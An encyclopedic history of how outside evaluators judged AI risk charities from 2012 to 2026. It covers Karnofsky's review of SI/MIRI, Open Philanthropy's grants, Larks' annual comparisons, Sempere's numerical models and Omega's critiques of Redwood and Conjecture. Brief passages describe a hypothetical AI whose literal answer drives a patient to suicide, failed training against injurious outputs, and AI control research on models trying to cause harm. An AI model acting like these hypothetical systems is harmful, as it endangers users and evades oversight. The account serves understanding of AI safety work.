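# Outside Evaluators of AI Risk Charities, 2012 to 2026

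## The first reviews: the Singularity Institute and MIRI, 2012 to 2017

Charities that work on AI risk try to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing a catastrophe, including human extinction. They depend on donations, but few donors can tell whether the research they pay for is any good. Since 2012, a few outside evaluators (people who assess a charity for donors without working for it) have published reviews of these charities, and some have also recommended or made grants. Holden Karnofsky wrote the first long review, which assessed the Singularity Institute (SI), a nonprofit founded in 2000 and renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013.

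Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld had started GiveWell in 2007, and it became known for estimating the cost-effectiveness of global health programmes. That method requires results that can be counted. A charity that hands out bed nets against malaria can count the nets, and trials show roughly how many deaths a net prevents, which allows a rough estimate of the cost per life saved. SI had no comparable results, because it produced theory about machines that nobody had built and aimed to prevent a disaster that might be decades away. In *Singularity Summit* (2010), a short GiveWell blog post, Karnofsky wrote that he did not see SI as a strong opportunity for donors. When a reader commented that the problem did not suit GiveWell's standard method, Karnofsky agreed.

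Nick Beckstead, who six years later led a formal investigation of MIRI, argued in the same comments that a small probability need not stop a donor from relying on the stakes instead of measurement. One vote has perhaps a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding a US presidential election, and nobody calls voting foolish for that reason. Karnofsky replied that he did not object to small probabilities as such, and would pay to avert a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths if he trusted the figures. He objected to relying entirely on the size of the reward when he had no sense of the probability at all. He called this "Pascal's Mugging", a term for giving in to anyone who promises a vast enough reward, and he put SI in that category. Beckstead thought one could still be confident that a probability lay above some low floor, but Karnofsky found SI's arguments so uncompelling that he could not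 name one.

### The post of May 2012

By 2012 GiveWell had opened GiveWell Labs, a project that considered giving opportunities of any kind, so SI was now within GiveWell's scope. Karnofsky (2012) explained at length on LessWrong, a forum popular with SI's supporters, why GiveWell still would not recommend it. GiveWell endorsed the lack of a recommendation, but the arguments were Karnofsky's own.

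As he understood it, SI argued that someone might soon build an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a computer far more intelligent than people in every relevant way. It would probably act to maximise a utility function, a numerical measure of how good each outcome is, and nobody would be able to stop it. Most utility functions would leave no place for what humans value, so someone first had to work out how to write a "Friendly" one, which SI meant to do.

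Karnofsky's first objection assumed that SI had built such a machine, had a formal argument that its goals were Friendly, and had got 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people to check the argument. Even then, he put the probability of disaster at over 90% if SI switched the machine on. The proof might contain a mistake, as proofs in cryptography often do, or it might be sound but rest on a bad definition of safety. The values might have terrible consequences that nobody foresaw, or the goals might be fine but the machine's picture of the world wrong. He believed more generally that "complex plans usually fail when unaccompanied by feedback loops", and this plan allowed no trial run.

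Luke Muehlhauser, SI's executive director, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, its best-known researcher, both replied that summer. Muehlhauser agreed that Friendly AI was very hard, but he thought the objection had force only if a safer alternative existed. Otherwise, he argued, it amounted to the claim that SI's theory could reduce the risk without removing it, which SI had always said. Karnofsky answered that there might be safer approaches nobody had thought of yet. Yudkowsky challenged Karnofsky's figure. He argued that human values are complicated, but finitely so, and asked what Karnofsky knew in advance that 100 excellent reviewers would all miss. He also denied that SI treated proof as a guarantee. He thought a proof that a machine would keep its goals while rewriting itself gave the project a chance, and that without one it was certain to fail. Yudkowsky's question was fair, since Karnofsky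 had admitted that he had no tight argument for his figure, but the worry about launching an untested design does not depend on that figure.

### Tools and agents

The alternative that Karnofsky had in mind was "tool" AI, and his example was Google Maps. The program considers many routes, scores each by distance and likely traffic, and displays the best. A user who dislikes the answer changes the settings and asks again. He reduced the difference between a tool and an agent to one line of a two-step program:

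1. Calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given a fixed set of data.
2. A tool then reports the action and its likely consequences to the user. An agent carries it out.

Practically all software could run in the first way, he wrote, so people should expect AGI to do so too. A tool has no wish to deceive anyone, and a powerful one could help researchers solve the Friendliness problem before anybody built an agent. SI had published almost nothing on the idea. By encouraging people to think about launching Friendly agents, he argued, it was steering them towards the more dangerous design, and if its work had any effect on the risk of extinction the effect would be to raise it. (He thought no effect far more likely.)

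Yudkowsky replied that "just show me the plan" is simple to say in English but hard to express in mathematics. Google Maps solves a small, well-understood problem, but a machine that plans cures for cancer cannot examine every possible plan. Its designers must decide how it searches, and the user may be unable to check what it finds. If it proposes a DNA sequence, no human can verify unaided how the resulting protein will fold. Telling the machine to prefer plans that people understand creates another problem, which he illustrated with a commenter's example: a patient asks for the cheapest way to be rid of a disease, the machine reports that death is certain and near, and the patient commits suicide. This meets the request because it ends the disease at no cost. Designing a safe tool would therefore take much the same expertise as designing a safe agent, and SI existed to house people with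 that expertise.

He also disputed the claim about ordinary software, noting that cars adjust their fuel mix and trading programs place orders without asking anyone. Muehlhauser added that agents are more powerful and therefore more profitable, so even if six careful teams built tools, a seventh might build an agent. Karnofsky had anticipated this objection. He thought a team reckless enough to build an agent would also ignore Friendliness theory, so the remedy was security against such teams.

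Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky have turned out closer to the truth about what people would build. Companies and individuals now routinely use AI systems as agents that carry out long tasks by themselves. But many of these agents are the same models that answer questions in a chat window, with permission to act added, which is roughly the separation Karnofsky described.

### A scenario with too many parts

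Karnofsky's remaining objection was that SI's scenario required too many things to be true at once. Friendliness theory would matter only if AGI arrived in a sudden jump. If narrower programs kept improving instead, they might change the world so much that theory written in 2012 became useless. He compared some of SI's work to designing Facebook before the Internet. Making programs competent might also make them safe, since programmers already judged an assistant like Siri by whether it helped people. He thought there was a more than 90% chance that SI's distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would end up looking nonsensical, irrelevant or unimportant.

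Muehlhauser replied that the argument needed much less than this. It needed only the claims that machines would eventually do most intellectual tasks, that they would not necessarily do what people like, and that research could improve the odds. None of these claims requires a sudden jump. He also said that SI's team would not rely on one theory, and that part of its job would be to learn which research was likely to stay relevant.

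As Karnofsky pointed out, that made SI's case more robust but SI itself harder to judge. Outsiders can check whether an organisation that promises a particular theory meets its deadlines, but they can check very little if it promises to do whatever reduces AI risk. Donors then have to trust the organisation's people, who must be impressive enough to justify that trust. This is still the central difficulty in evaluating the field.

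### Judging the organisation

Karnofsky did not find SI's people impressive enough. SI's supporters cited the investor Peter Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil as backers, but he could find no statement from either endorsing its views. SI had set few measurable goals, and he wanted it to attempt something that strangers would recognise as an achievement, such as a commercially viable invention. He thought its staff believed themselves unusually rational without good evidence. They spent much of their time on blog posts and rationality training. In 2009 SI had also lost $118,803 to theft, about 22% of its $541,080 budget for the year.

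Muehlhauser conceded much of this. He had read a draft, and Karnofsky printed his comment at the top of the post. It said that the complaints were either correct, "especially re: past organizational competence", or ones that SI had not answered in clear writing. In the discussion below the post, Muehlhauser added that when he took over and telephoned SI's advisers, most told him that nobody from SI had ever asked them for advice. He had since introduced a donor database, expense tracking and basic bookkeeping. He wrote that these came straight out of *Nonprofits for Dummies* and that lack of money was not what had kept SI from doing them earlier. He also accepted that SI lacked impressive endorsements and said that it had not tried very hard to get them. But he defended the blog posts and the training, arguing that SI had to build a community before it could find the few million dollars a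 year and the exceptional mathematicians that a research team would need.

Many supporters had told Karnofsky that even a tiny chance of success would justify a donation, given the stakes. He rejected this argument for the reasons he had given in 2010. SI's leaders also rejected it, and Muehlhauser did so because he thought the chance was not tiny.

Karnofsky advised donors to withhold money from SI. Those committed to reducing the risk of human extinction could put the money into a donor-advised fund, an account that holds donations until the donor chooses a charity, and label it for that purpose. He thought the incentive would help SI's mission more than a gift would, though he added that SI should probably have some funding. Muehlhauser objected that improvements cost money and that SI was improving fast. Karnofsky also promised to read up to 50,000 words of reply officially authorised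 by SI, to give SI a reason to choose its best material. Muehlhauser offered three texts totalling 13,940 words.

Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky did not persuade Karnofsky. They disagreed with him about which organisations to compare SI with, and no new fact about SI could settle that. They thought it enough to show that AI risk was overwhelmingly important and that SI compared well with the few other groups working on it. Karnofsky compared SI with every organisation that asks for donations.

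### What had changed by 2016

By 2016 Karnofsky ran the Open Philanthropy Project, a large funder that had grown out of GiveWell Labs and is now called Coefficient Giving. He announced in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that the subject would be a major priority for that year, and in September he explained the reversal.

Karnofsky's scepticism had rested less on the argument about tools than on the lack of expert support for SI. He had assumed that if the risk were real, some community of experts would know about it. Since experts did not endorse SI, they presumably had strong counterarguments that they had not bothered to write down, and the tool argument was his best guess at what those were. Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* describes how he gave up this reasoning. He moved to San Francisco in 2013, met people who worked in AI, and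 found that their colleagues mostly had not thought about the question or feared looking unserious. He had also expected AI researchers to ignore or pan *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book, because its message was so close to SI's. Instead it drew a good deal of praise, Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, agreed that there was a real problem, and the critics did not use the tool argument. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) concluded that no established field contained the relevant experts.

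He also conceded some points about tools. Reinforcement learning, which trains a program by rewarding what it does, seemed to make agents easier to build than tools, and modern methods made a program's reasoning much harder to inspect than he had supposed. He still valued feedback loops, but reading the history of philanthropy had persuaded him that people sometimes achieve a great deal by reasoning alone. He added that MIRI had become a better-run organisation.

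By early 2015 he regarded the value alignment problem, the difficulty of giving AI systems goals that match human values, as a real risk. He had in effect abandoned one of his two probabilities from 2012, the probability that Friendliness would prove irrelevant. The other concerned a launch that has never happened.

Losing the experts matters more to an evaluator than either number, because Karnofsky had used endorsements as a substitute for a measurable result. If nobody was qualified to endorse MIRI, the lack of endorsements was weak evidence about its quality, and an evaluator who wanted an expert opinion would have to organise one.

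### The technical review of 2016

Open Philanthropy reviewed MIRI's main research programme, "Agent Foundations", when it was considering a grant to MIRI. The programme was a highly theoretical effort to work out how a reliable reasoning machine should be designed.

1. MIRI picked five papers or results from the previous 18 months that it considered particularly noteworthy. At Open Philanthropy's request the selection leaned towards newer staff, because a larger grant would pay for more people like them. Four of the five dealt with logical uncertainty: how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too much computing to verify.
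2. Four technical advisers, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, divided four of the papers among them, two advisers to a paper.
3. Open Philanthropy commissioned outside reviews of the same four from seven computer science professors and one graduate student. The fifth item, a result called logical induction, was unpublished and MIRI wanted it kept confidential, so only Christiano and Daniel Dewey, a programme officer, heard it presented and reviewed it.
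4. Dewey separately spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research programme and what it had to do with making AI safer.
5. The advisers then met for a day with Dewey, Karnofsky and Beckstead, who was leading the investigation.

The reviewers found most of the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". One paper, on getting a proof-checking program to reason about itself, received praise, and readers disagreed about another. Asked about overall productivity, the advisers thought the reviewed output was comparable to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without supervision, and that a supervised student would do substantially better.

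Open Philanthropy was more tentative about the relevance of MIRI's work. Its advisers generally did not think that solving MIRI's research problems would be crucial, though some saw value in versions of the programme. They agreed most strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, led to transformative AI within 20 years. AI has since developed through deep learning, so this part of the verdict has become more damaging.

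MIRI had told Open Philanthropy beforehand that reviewers would probably be unimpressed unless they had far more time to discuss the work, whether or not MIRI had made substantial progress. If that is right, the poor reviews are hardly evidence of the work's quality, because good and bad work were equally likely to get them. Open Philanthropy saw no compelling alternative to asking reviewers. A commenter on MIRI's autumn fundraising appeal doubted that specialists could be so far from understanding the work, especially when several of the people running the review had worked with MIRI before.

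In a mild public response, MIRI (2016) called the reviews "generally negative" and most of the criticisms reasonable, and noted that its predictions had been low-confidence. It stood by two of the papers the reviewers had rated poorly, because they had led directly to logical induction. It suggested that if the reviewers could not foresee this, either MIRI had explained itself badly or the importance of such papers is hard to judge from the papers alone.

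Open Philanthropy had considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, enough for four to six more full-time researchers. It gave only $500,000 for one year because of the doubts about MIRI's research. It still made a grant for several reasons. It distrusted its own assessment, partly because Christiano, who had thought about these questions longest, was also the most optimistic about MIRI. MIRI had been writing in depth about value alignment since 2001, when hardly anyone else was, and the advisers generally agreed that it deserved some support for that. MIRI also attracted researchers to the field and thought differently from everyone else in it. A small part of the grant was to thank MIRI's staff for the time they had spent on the review.

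None of this used an estimate of cost-effectiveness. Open Philanthropy wrote that one could defend any figure between nothing and $1.5 million a year, and that it chose the one that best signalled its attitude. It had dropped GiveWell's method entirely and relied instead on a panel's opinion, adjusted for the panel's doubts about its own judgment.

### One good review, and a larger grant

Open Philanthropy's attitude changed within about a year. In October 2017 it recommended a grant to MIRI of $3.75 million over three years, or $1.25 million a year, aiming to cover about half of MIRI's budget. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* gives two main reasons. First, Open Philanthropy had made more grants in the field, so it worried less that a large one would look like a special endorsement. Second, it had received a very positive review of MIRI's work on logical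 induction from a machine learning researcher who cared about AI safety and whom the wider field regarded as outstanding. It had not previously found such a well-qualified reviewer who was so enthusiastic.

One anonymous reader's opinion is weak support for an increase of that size, and Open Philanthropy did not claim that it settled the matter. Its advisers' views, on balance, still left it sceptical of MIRI's research, but it judged that there was now a more robust case that the research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". That can be enough for a funder that expects a few large successes to make up for many failures. In 2010, by contrast, Karnofsky could not place SI's chance of success above any threshold.

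The sceptical commenter had bet Carl Shulman, a researcher long involved in these debates, $1,000 at even odds that Open Philanthropy's next review would not be more favourable to MIRI's research. The commenter lost and paid. The bet was about the evaluator's opinion, so its outcome is not evidence of whether the research was good.

Open Philanthropy had planned a deeper reassessment two years after the first grant, and had written that it would continue funding MIRI only if it saw a stronger case for the research or some other new benefit. Its next grant for MIRI's general support came in February 2019 and eventually reached $2,652,500. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* (2019) reports no new technical review. It describes the pros and cons as much the same as before and says a committee set the amount by combining its members' judgements.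 A further $7,703,750 in 2020 brought general support since 2016 to about $14.6 million.

By then donors no longer had the kind of independent review they had relied on in 2012. Karnofsky had written about SI as an outsider with no money in it, and was free to advise readers not to give. Open Philanthropy was explaining its own grants, in write-ups that MIRI's staff read before publication, to donors whose gifts would add to those grants. The write-ups were candid, and in 2016 they were harsher than most critics would have dared to be. But they explained why Open Philanthropy had funded MIRI, and donors still had to work out whether MIRI needed more money.

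## Yearly comparisons and numerical estimates, 2016 to 2021

From 2016, Larks, a pseudonymous writer with a background in professional investment, published an annual review of AI risk charities on the EA Forum, a website for people who try to work out how their time and money can do the most good. The reviews gave donors an assessment from someone other than the field's largest funder. In *2019 AI Alignment Literature Review and Charity Comparison*, Larks compared the work to GiveWell's evaluation of health charities and to a securities analyst's evaluation of possible investments.

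Larks objected to Open Philanthropy's habit of limiting some grants to half of what a charity needed. He argued that valuable work might go unfunded, and that even if other donors made up the difference, the charity would have spent money finding them and they would have spent time on research. Larks was an outsider with many ties to the field: he had been a summer fellow at the Singularity Institute, had once applied for a job at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), an Oxford research centre, and in 2018 listed ten organisations where he had friends.

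### How the reviews worked

Each edition followed much the same routine:

1. Larks read papers that each organisation had produced over the past year and wrote a short opinion of most of them.
2. He weighed the output against the organisation's budget, to get a sense of its average cost-effectiveness.
3. He divided the organisation's cash and promised grants by its budget for the coming year. The result, in years of spending, showed how urgently it needed money.
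4. He sent draft sections to many of the organisations, published the review and revealed where he would give.

Larks used no calculation in the second step. He admitted in an early edition that he had "once again failed to reduce charity selection to a science" and had weighed productivity against resources subjectively.

Larks concentrated on papers because they were easier to measure than outreach. Interest in AI safety had grown, but nobody could say whose efforts deserved the credit. He also thought much of the new research was poor, including many papers that amounted to a proposal to let machine learning work out ethics. He mostly kept to what he called a "non-aggression convention" and did not name the weak work, although he had seen people he respected admire papers he considered worthless. This makes the reviews less useful as criticism, since readers cannot tell whether he left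 out a paper because it was bad or because he had no time to read it.

The 2017 edition gave separate sections to six organisations. The 2018 edition covered 18, including company laboratories such as OpenAI and Google's DeepMind. The 2021 edition covered 23 research organisations, plus eight funders and support groups.

A group can produce excellent papers and have no use for more money, so its average output is an uncertain guide to what an extra donation would achieve. Larks praised research at OpenAI and DeepMind but did not think a small donor could make much difference to it. FHI seemed to him to need talent more than money. Another Oxford centre, the Global Priorities Institute, had to raise the full cost of a four- or five-year contract before it could hire anyone. In 2021 Redwood Research, a new AI safety group, suggested that extra funding would not add much to its output.

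The average also favours established groups, because new ones have no track record to judge. Larks accepted this bias. He thought that people who knew the founders should fund a new organisation first and that strangers should start funding it later, as happens when a start-up goes public.

The reserves figures told donors something about the next dollar, though Larks called them suggestive only. In 2018 they looked like this (the figure for the last organisation follows from numbers he gave):

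| Organisation | Budget for 2019 | Reserves, in years |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI | $4.8 million | 1.5 |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), Berkeley | $3 million | 2 |
| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), Cambridge | $1 million | 1.25 |
| Ought, a San Francisco research group | $1 million | 0.5 |
| Effective Altruism Foundation | $925,000 | 1.5 |
| AI Impacts, which studies when advanced AI might arrive | $360,000 | just over 1 |
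| Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) | $500,000 | 0.6 |

Larks thought a year's reserves should be plenty. A reader replied that a charity with one fundraising drive a year would come close to bankruptcy every year. Larks had assumed a group with a year's money in December would last until the next December even if it raised nothing, and that donors could rescue it then. He conceded that this was rather unfair, since it left other December donors to give first, and that 18 months might be more reasonable. The 2021 edition used 18 months as the threshold.

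### A small institute with many papers

GCRI is a small, dispersed group led by Seth Baum that studies several kinds of catastrophe. In 2018 it spent about $140,000, and Baum was its only full-time researcher. Larks reviewed nine of its papers, so it spent under $16,000 per paper reviewed. He considered CSER the closest comparison. CSER had a budget of about $1 million, or about $125,000 for each of the eight works he reviewed, which included a popular book and a modification that added superintelligence to the computer game Civilization V.

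Larks did not publish these ratios, and they are rough. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, CSER's executive director, replied with 14 more publications from the same period. Counting those lowers CSER's figure to about $45,000, still nearly three times GCRI's. Several of the 14 were about topics such as waterbirds and invasive species. He also explained that most of CSER's first researchers had started in 2016 and that journal papers take time to publish, so counts from the earlier years had understated its output. Larks had already suspected something similar.

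A count of papers does not measure their quality or their relevance to AI. Only three of GCRI's nine papers were mainly about AI, and Larks said he was not qualified to judge the work on nuclear war. One of the three tried to measure a disagreement about AI risk between two thinkers. It split the dispute into three claims, estimated how probable each thinker considered them, and then added the authors' own probability that each thinker was right. The last step puzzled Larks because it seemed to guarantee that the answer would match the authors' opinion. Adam Gleave, who had won a lottery to direct a pool of other donors' money, gave some of it to GCRI but advised the institute to put quality ahead of quantity, which Larks found plausible advice.

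GCRI's need for money was just as hard to judge. It had about $280,000, of which $250,000 had arrived recently. That would last two years at its 2018 rate of spending, but only about seven months if it carried out its plan to spend $500,000 a year and employ its three main staff full time. Whether it urgently needed money therefore depended on whether it should expand. Larks, who donated to GCRI, thought it fairly safe to give existing staff more hours, but warned that small groups often become less productive as they grow.

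In 2021 GCRI spent $415,000, about three times as much as in 2018. That year Larks reviewed five papers that GCRI had led and a statement on the riot at the US Capitol. The comparison is crude because he never claimed to cover everything, but it fits his warning.

### MIRI stops publishing

In November 2018, MIRI announced that it would keep most of its results to itself unless it decided to release them. According to Larks, it had published almost nothing that year apart from some blog posts and a few joint papers.

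Larks found MIRI's secrecy "very awkward to deal with". If donors insist on seeing papers, researchers may publish something dangerous to get paid, but accepting secrecy leaves donors with no protection against people who are doing nothing. MIRI might have had good reasons for its silence, but it might also have failed to produce anything publishable, or have enjoyed believing that it had exciting secrets. A few large donors could have read the work and vouched for it to everyone else, but if MIRI had such an arrangement, it had not told Larks. After supporting MIRI for many years, he gave it nothing, citing first its lack of disclosure and then its large budget and reserves.

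In December 2020 MIRI announced that the research it had begun in 2017 had been disappointing and that it was winding the work down. Most of its engineers left. Larks wrote that this hardly changed his opinion of MIRI, because he had never given it much credit for results he could not see. Donors lost nothing through his caution in this case, though one case does not prove that secret research usually fails. Open Philanthropy had made its largest grant to MIRI earlier in 2020. By the end of 2021 MIRI had about $30 million, partly from large cryptocurrency donations, and was not asking the public for money.

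### Where Larks gave

Larks wrote his own choices in rot13, an easily reversed cipher that shifts each letter 13 places along the alphabet. He wanted readers to reach their own conclusions before seeing his.

In 2018 he chose CHAI and GCRI. CHAI had impressed him with the quality and volume of its work, and he thought it had more room for funding than FHI. But CHAI's reserves would last longer than those of any other group in the table. He passed over Ought, which had the shortest reserves, because he thought its need was slightly less than that of some others. Ought was waiting to hear about another grant from Open Philanthropy, though it expected to have room for more money afterwards. He evidently gave less weight to reserves, his measure of urgency, than to his opinion of the research. He also planned to pay individual researchers for useful work they had already done, with no application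 process.

In 2021 Larks gave to the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which pools donations and makes grants for work meant to improve the long-run future. Many of the groups whose research he liked best were companies or already had enough money, and others disclosed too little for him to evaluate. He valued the LTFF's support for independent researchers. He had also asked the organisations which other group they would most like to see funded, and the LTFF was by far the most common answer. Some may have hoped for grants from it, but Larks thought most of the answers were sincere.

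His donation to the LTFF seems inconsistent with his treatment of MIRI. In the same edition he complained that the LTFF's website was about eight months, 55 grants and $3.5 million out of date, but he gave anyway because the fund's managers had privately shown him enough. His readers had not seen that material and had to trust him, much as he had once wished that MIRI's large donors would vouch for it. He had also written in 2018 that he preferred to evaluate where to donate himself rather than outsource the decision. In 2021 a reader asked which research organisation he would have picked if he had excluded funds and support groups, since larger funders and the LTFF itself could have learned from the answer.

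### Objections from readers and charities

Larks had a mild preference for groups outside the San Francisco Bay Area. He considered the region very expensive and socially and politically dysfunctional, and he thought funders favoured it because they lived there. A reader of the 2021 edition replied that comparing similar organisations, such as OpenAI and Anthropic with DeepMind in London, or CHAI with groups in Oxford, would now give better evidence than these general arguments. The reader added that no region had a better record of producing technology companies. Larks doubted that such a small, messy sample would settle anything. He also thought the question hardly mattered, because an organisation's location told him little more once he had read its papers, and he believed he had given more to Bay Area groups than to others. This is a good defence of his donations, but it leaves little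 reason to keep the preference, except for groups too new to have any papers.

Larks and Alex Flint disagreed more deeply about what research is for. In Larks' model of success, researchers identify interesting problems, which attracts people to the field, then solve them, which attracts more people through prestige, and the cycle repeats. Flint, in *Reflections on Larks’ 2020 AI alignment literature review*, called this "completely wrong". Flint argued that growth by default makes deep work harder, as in a large company or codebase, because most people cannot ignore the mess accumulating around them. A commenter thought the comparison was exaggerated and blamed the pressure to publish. Flint then narrowed the claim, saying that it is fine to help people who already want to work on the problem but not to lure people in with prestige.

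Flint approved of Larks' decision to read papers instead of counting them, but doubted that anyone could quickly tell which ones were deep. Even years later, it was hard to say which work from 2012 had advanced the field. Flint was also troubled that after 20 years nobody had found a way to turn large sums of money into progress. If that is right, a better ranking of charities would help donors less than they might hope.

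Some of the organisations influenced what readers saw. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), which provides support services to university research groups, asked Larks to delete its section after he published the 2018 edition. He reluctantly did so and withdrew any suggestion that it might be a good place to donate. Three years later, when BERI was seeking donations from the public, he named it as his probable second choice. In 2018, GCRI also told him things that he could not repeat but that may have affected his conclusion.

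By 2021 Larks had conflicts of interest that he could not disclose individually because of another ethical obligation, so he told readers to assume he might have a conflict with any organisation in the review. A reader pointed out that a warning about every organisation was no use, and suggested stating whether Larks had no conflict, a mild one or a stronger one with each. Larks had tried this in a draft, but he could not reveal even that a particular conflict existed.

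Larks advertised for a research assistant in the same edition. He had less time, the field was larger, and he was spending more of his effort collecting scattered information and less analysing it. That edition was the last of the six. Later "shallow reviews" of alignment research continued to survey who was working on what, but without the advice to donors.

### Sempere's attempt at numbers

Nuño Sempere tried to make this kind of judgement more quantitative. He began with a retrospective on how the people and projects that the LTFF funded in 2018 and 2019 had done. Larks thought it was excellent and read it as generally quite positive about the fund. Sempere later estimated that the retrospective contained two significant mistakes and about six minor ones across 24 grants.

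Sempere disclosed these errors in *Shallow evaluations of longtermist organizations* (2021), where he set out the questions that must be answered to estimate an organisation's impact numerically. His most detailed case was the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), which studies how to produce food if, for example, smoke from a nuclear war blocked out the sun. ALLFED already had a numerical model he could test, which compared its cause with work on AI risk.

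The model covers two disasters, a full-scale nuclear war and a catastrophe that kills 10% of the population. It combines the probability of each disaster with the difference ALLFED's work would make, then compares the result with the value of spending the money on AI risk. With ALLFED's inputs, the model gave a probability of about 95% that extra money for alternative foods was more cost-effective than money for AI risk at the time, and about 60% that this would still be true of the hundred-millionth dollar. With inputs from Anders Sandberg, a researcher at FHI, the probabilities rose to about 100% and 80%.

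Sempere kept the model's structure but replaced the guesses he disagreed with, including those about cost overruns and how much ALLFED's work would help if anyone had to use it. His version gave about 50% for extra money now and 15% for the whole $100 million. He endorsed the first figure and thought the second was too low. Reasonable people could therefore enter their own guesses into the same model and get anything from about 50% to near certainty. Sempere concluded that the 95% was not trustworthy, but that the case for working on the problem was more robust than one might have thought, since it held up even with a sceptic's numbers.

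None of this showed whether ALLFED itself was any good. Sempere was at first inclined to trust ALLFED's account of its work, but some of his colleagues doubted its competence. He asked how many staff it had and how much it spent, but got no answer. He thought independent experts might resolve most of the remaining doubt, as Open Philanthropy had hoped they would when it commissioned reviews of MIRI.

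Sempere had no model to adjust for other organisations. For CSER, he skimmed the researchers' past work and judged that about five had aims matching his own, about 14 were "unaligned or unproductive", and four were in between. Commenters called this "almost unfairly subjective", and he reported the criticism alongside the count. Larks later wrote that he also had the impression that many CSER researchers were not really focused on the long-run future. This is weak confirmation, because the two may agree only because they share an outlook.

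Sempere did not produce a ranking like GiveWell's. To do so, he would have had to quantify every remaining uncertainty about each organisation and then convert all their results into a common unit. There is no obvious unit for comparing a change in British parliamentary procedure, a briefing for the US Congress and a plan for growing food without sunlight. He warned readers not to use the evaluations for real decisions as they stood. He also mostly left out the organisations that Larks covered, so the evaluations barely tested whether numbers could help donors choose between groups doing technical AI safety research.

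## Anonymous critics, Zvi Mowshowitz and individual donors, 2022 to 2026

In March 2023 a group of critics sharing the pseudonym "Omega" began to name research they thought was bad, which Larks had mostly avoided doing. Omega planned to examine organisations that received more than $10 million a year and had faced little outside evaluation. The first post in the series, *Critiques of Prominent AI Safety Labs* (2023), described the group as two technical AI safety researchers, one of them senior, and others who knew the San Francisco Bay Area community well. The members thought signing their names would be "professionally unwise".

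Omega argued that newcomers to the field chose employers by their prominence, because people who knew an organisation's faults discussed them only in private. The critiques drew on published research, conversations with current and former staff, and Omega's own observations. Each organisation saw a draft before publication.

### Redwood Research

Omega started with Redwood Research, a nonprofit founded in 2021 to do technical AI safety work. Redwood had received just over $21 million, $20 million of it from Open Philanthropy. About a third of the money went to Constellation, an office that Redwood ran for several AI safety groups. Open Philanthropy had made its first $10 million grant when Redwood had little to show beyond its founders' reputations.

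Omega suspected that personal ties had made Open Philanthropy less critical of Redwood. One of the funder's co-chief executives sat on Redwood's board, and another board member was married to an Open Philanthropy grantmaker. Two of Redwood's leaders were, or had been, in relationships with a different grantmaker. Many of Open Philanthropy's staff also worked at Constellation. A commenter replied that responsible funders often take board seats, which is true but does not address the other ties. Omega also pointed out that Redwood had little reason to write up its research for strangers, since its main funder could learn about it in person. That leaves other donors with less evidence than they would if the funder were more distant.

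Omega called Redwood's output underwhelming for the money. Conferences had accepted two of Redwood's papers. Omega thought the better one was no more impressive than a paper mostly by two independent researchers, or another by two PhD students, though it admitted choosing strong papers for the comparison. It also wrote that Redwood had 3.5 times the funding of CHAI, the Berkeley centre Larks had supported, but less than 3.5 times the output. That ratio seems to include the money for Constellation. By Omega's figures, Redwood had about $14 million for its own work over two years, or $7 million a year, which is about 2.3 times CHAI's $3 million. Omega acknowledged that the two organisations had similar numbers of people working on extreme risks.

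In its first big project, Redwood had tried to train a language model never to write a continuation in which somebody gets injured. The model still failed on randomly chosen prompts. Omega found this "wholly unsurprising", because hundreds of researchers had spent almost a decade on similar defences with little success. Omega also thought a better literature review could have saved time and money.

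Jacob Steinhardt, who had advised Redwood and had also advised Open Philanthropy on its 2016 review of MIRI, objected that anyone can tell this kind of story about an ambitious project once it has failed. People had warned him against many of his most successful projects for the same reason. He thought Redwood had chosen a good problem but had been too slow to drop approaches that were not working. Omega agreed about the choice of problem and edited the post. Nate Thomas, Redwood's chief executive, said the team had reviewed the literature and consulted experts before starting. But Steinhardt recalled that the team had later lost a few weeks to what was essentially a known problem, which supported Omega's criticism about the literature.

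Thomas also conceded that Redwood's most important error had been growing too quickly, that it produced research too slowly, and that some staff had an unexpectedly bad time because their managers were inexperienced. Karnofsky and Ajeya Cotra, a colleague at Open Philanthropy, had warned him about growth several times. Open Philanthropy's closeness to Redwood had therefore helped it see the problem before Omega did. Redwood grew anyway, and outside donors did not hear the warnings. Thomas did not address the ties to Open Philanthropy or the shortage of senior researchers in his reply.

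The charges about working conditions were harder to check because Omega withheld details to protect its sources. It had heard of people losing their jobs after a personal difficulty made them temporarily less productive, and of trial periods as long as four months. Redwood privately disputed a statement that its leaders did not see work culture as a priority. Omega withdrew one complaint about Constellation after learning that the incident happened elsewhere. It also corrected a claim that Redwood had received more than any other nonprofit lab Open Philanthropy funded, because OpenAI had received $30 million while it was a nonprofit.

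Omega estimated that Redwood could have done the same research for $4 million to $8 million over two years. A commenter doubted that Open Philanthropy would have given the savings to anyone else, since it had more money than good places to put it. Steinhardt replied that Redwood had also used up grantmakers' time, and that Open Philanthropy had failed to fund some academics who seemed to him obvious choices. An Open Philanthropy grantmaker then said that Steinhardt had sent a list of such people months earlier. The grantmaker promised to talk to several of them and admitted having been slower than necessary to make contact, a more specific admission than most evaluations in this field have drawn from a funder.

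Redwood did its best-known research later, including its work on AI control, the study of how to use a model safely even if it is trying to cause harm. This supports Steinhardt's warning about judging an ambitious group early, but it does not show that the first $20 million was well spent.

### Conjecture

Omega's second critique, in June 2023, was harsher. It was about Conjecture, a London company founded in late 2021 that had raised about $10 million, mostly from venture capitalists, and grown from four employees to at least 22. Omega thought that all of Conjecture's alignment research combined would not meet the standard for a single workshop paper, which is lower than the standard for a conference paper. It advised researchers to work almost anywhere else in AI safety and funders to withhold money until Conjecture had better governance and better results.

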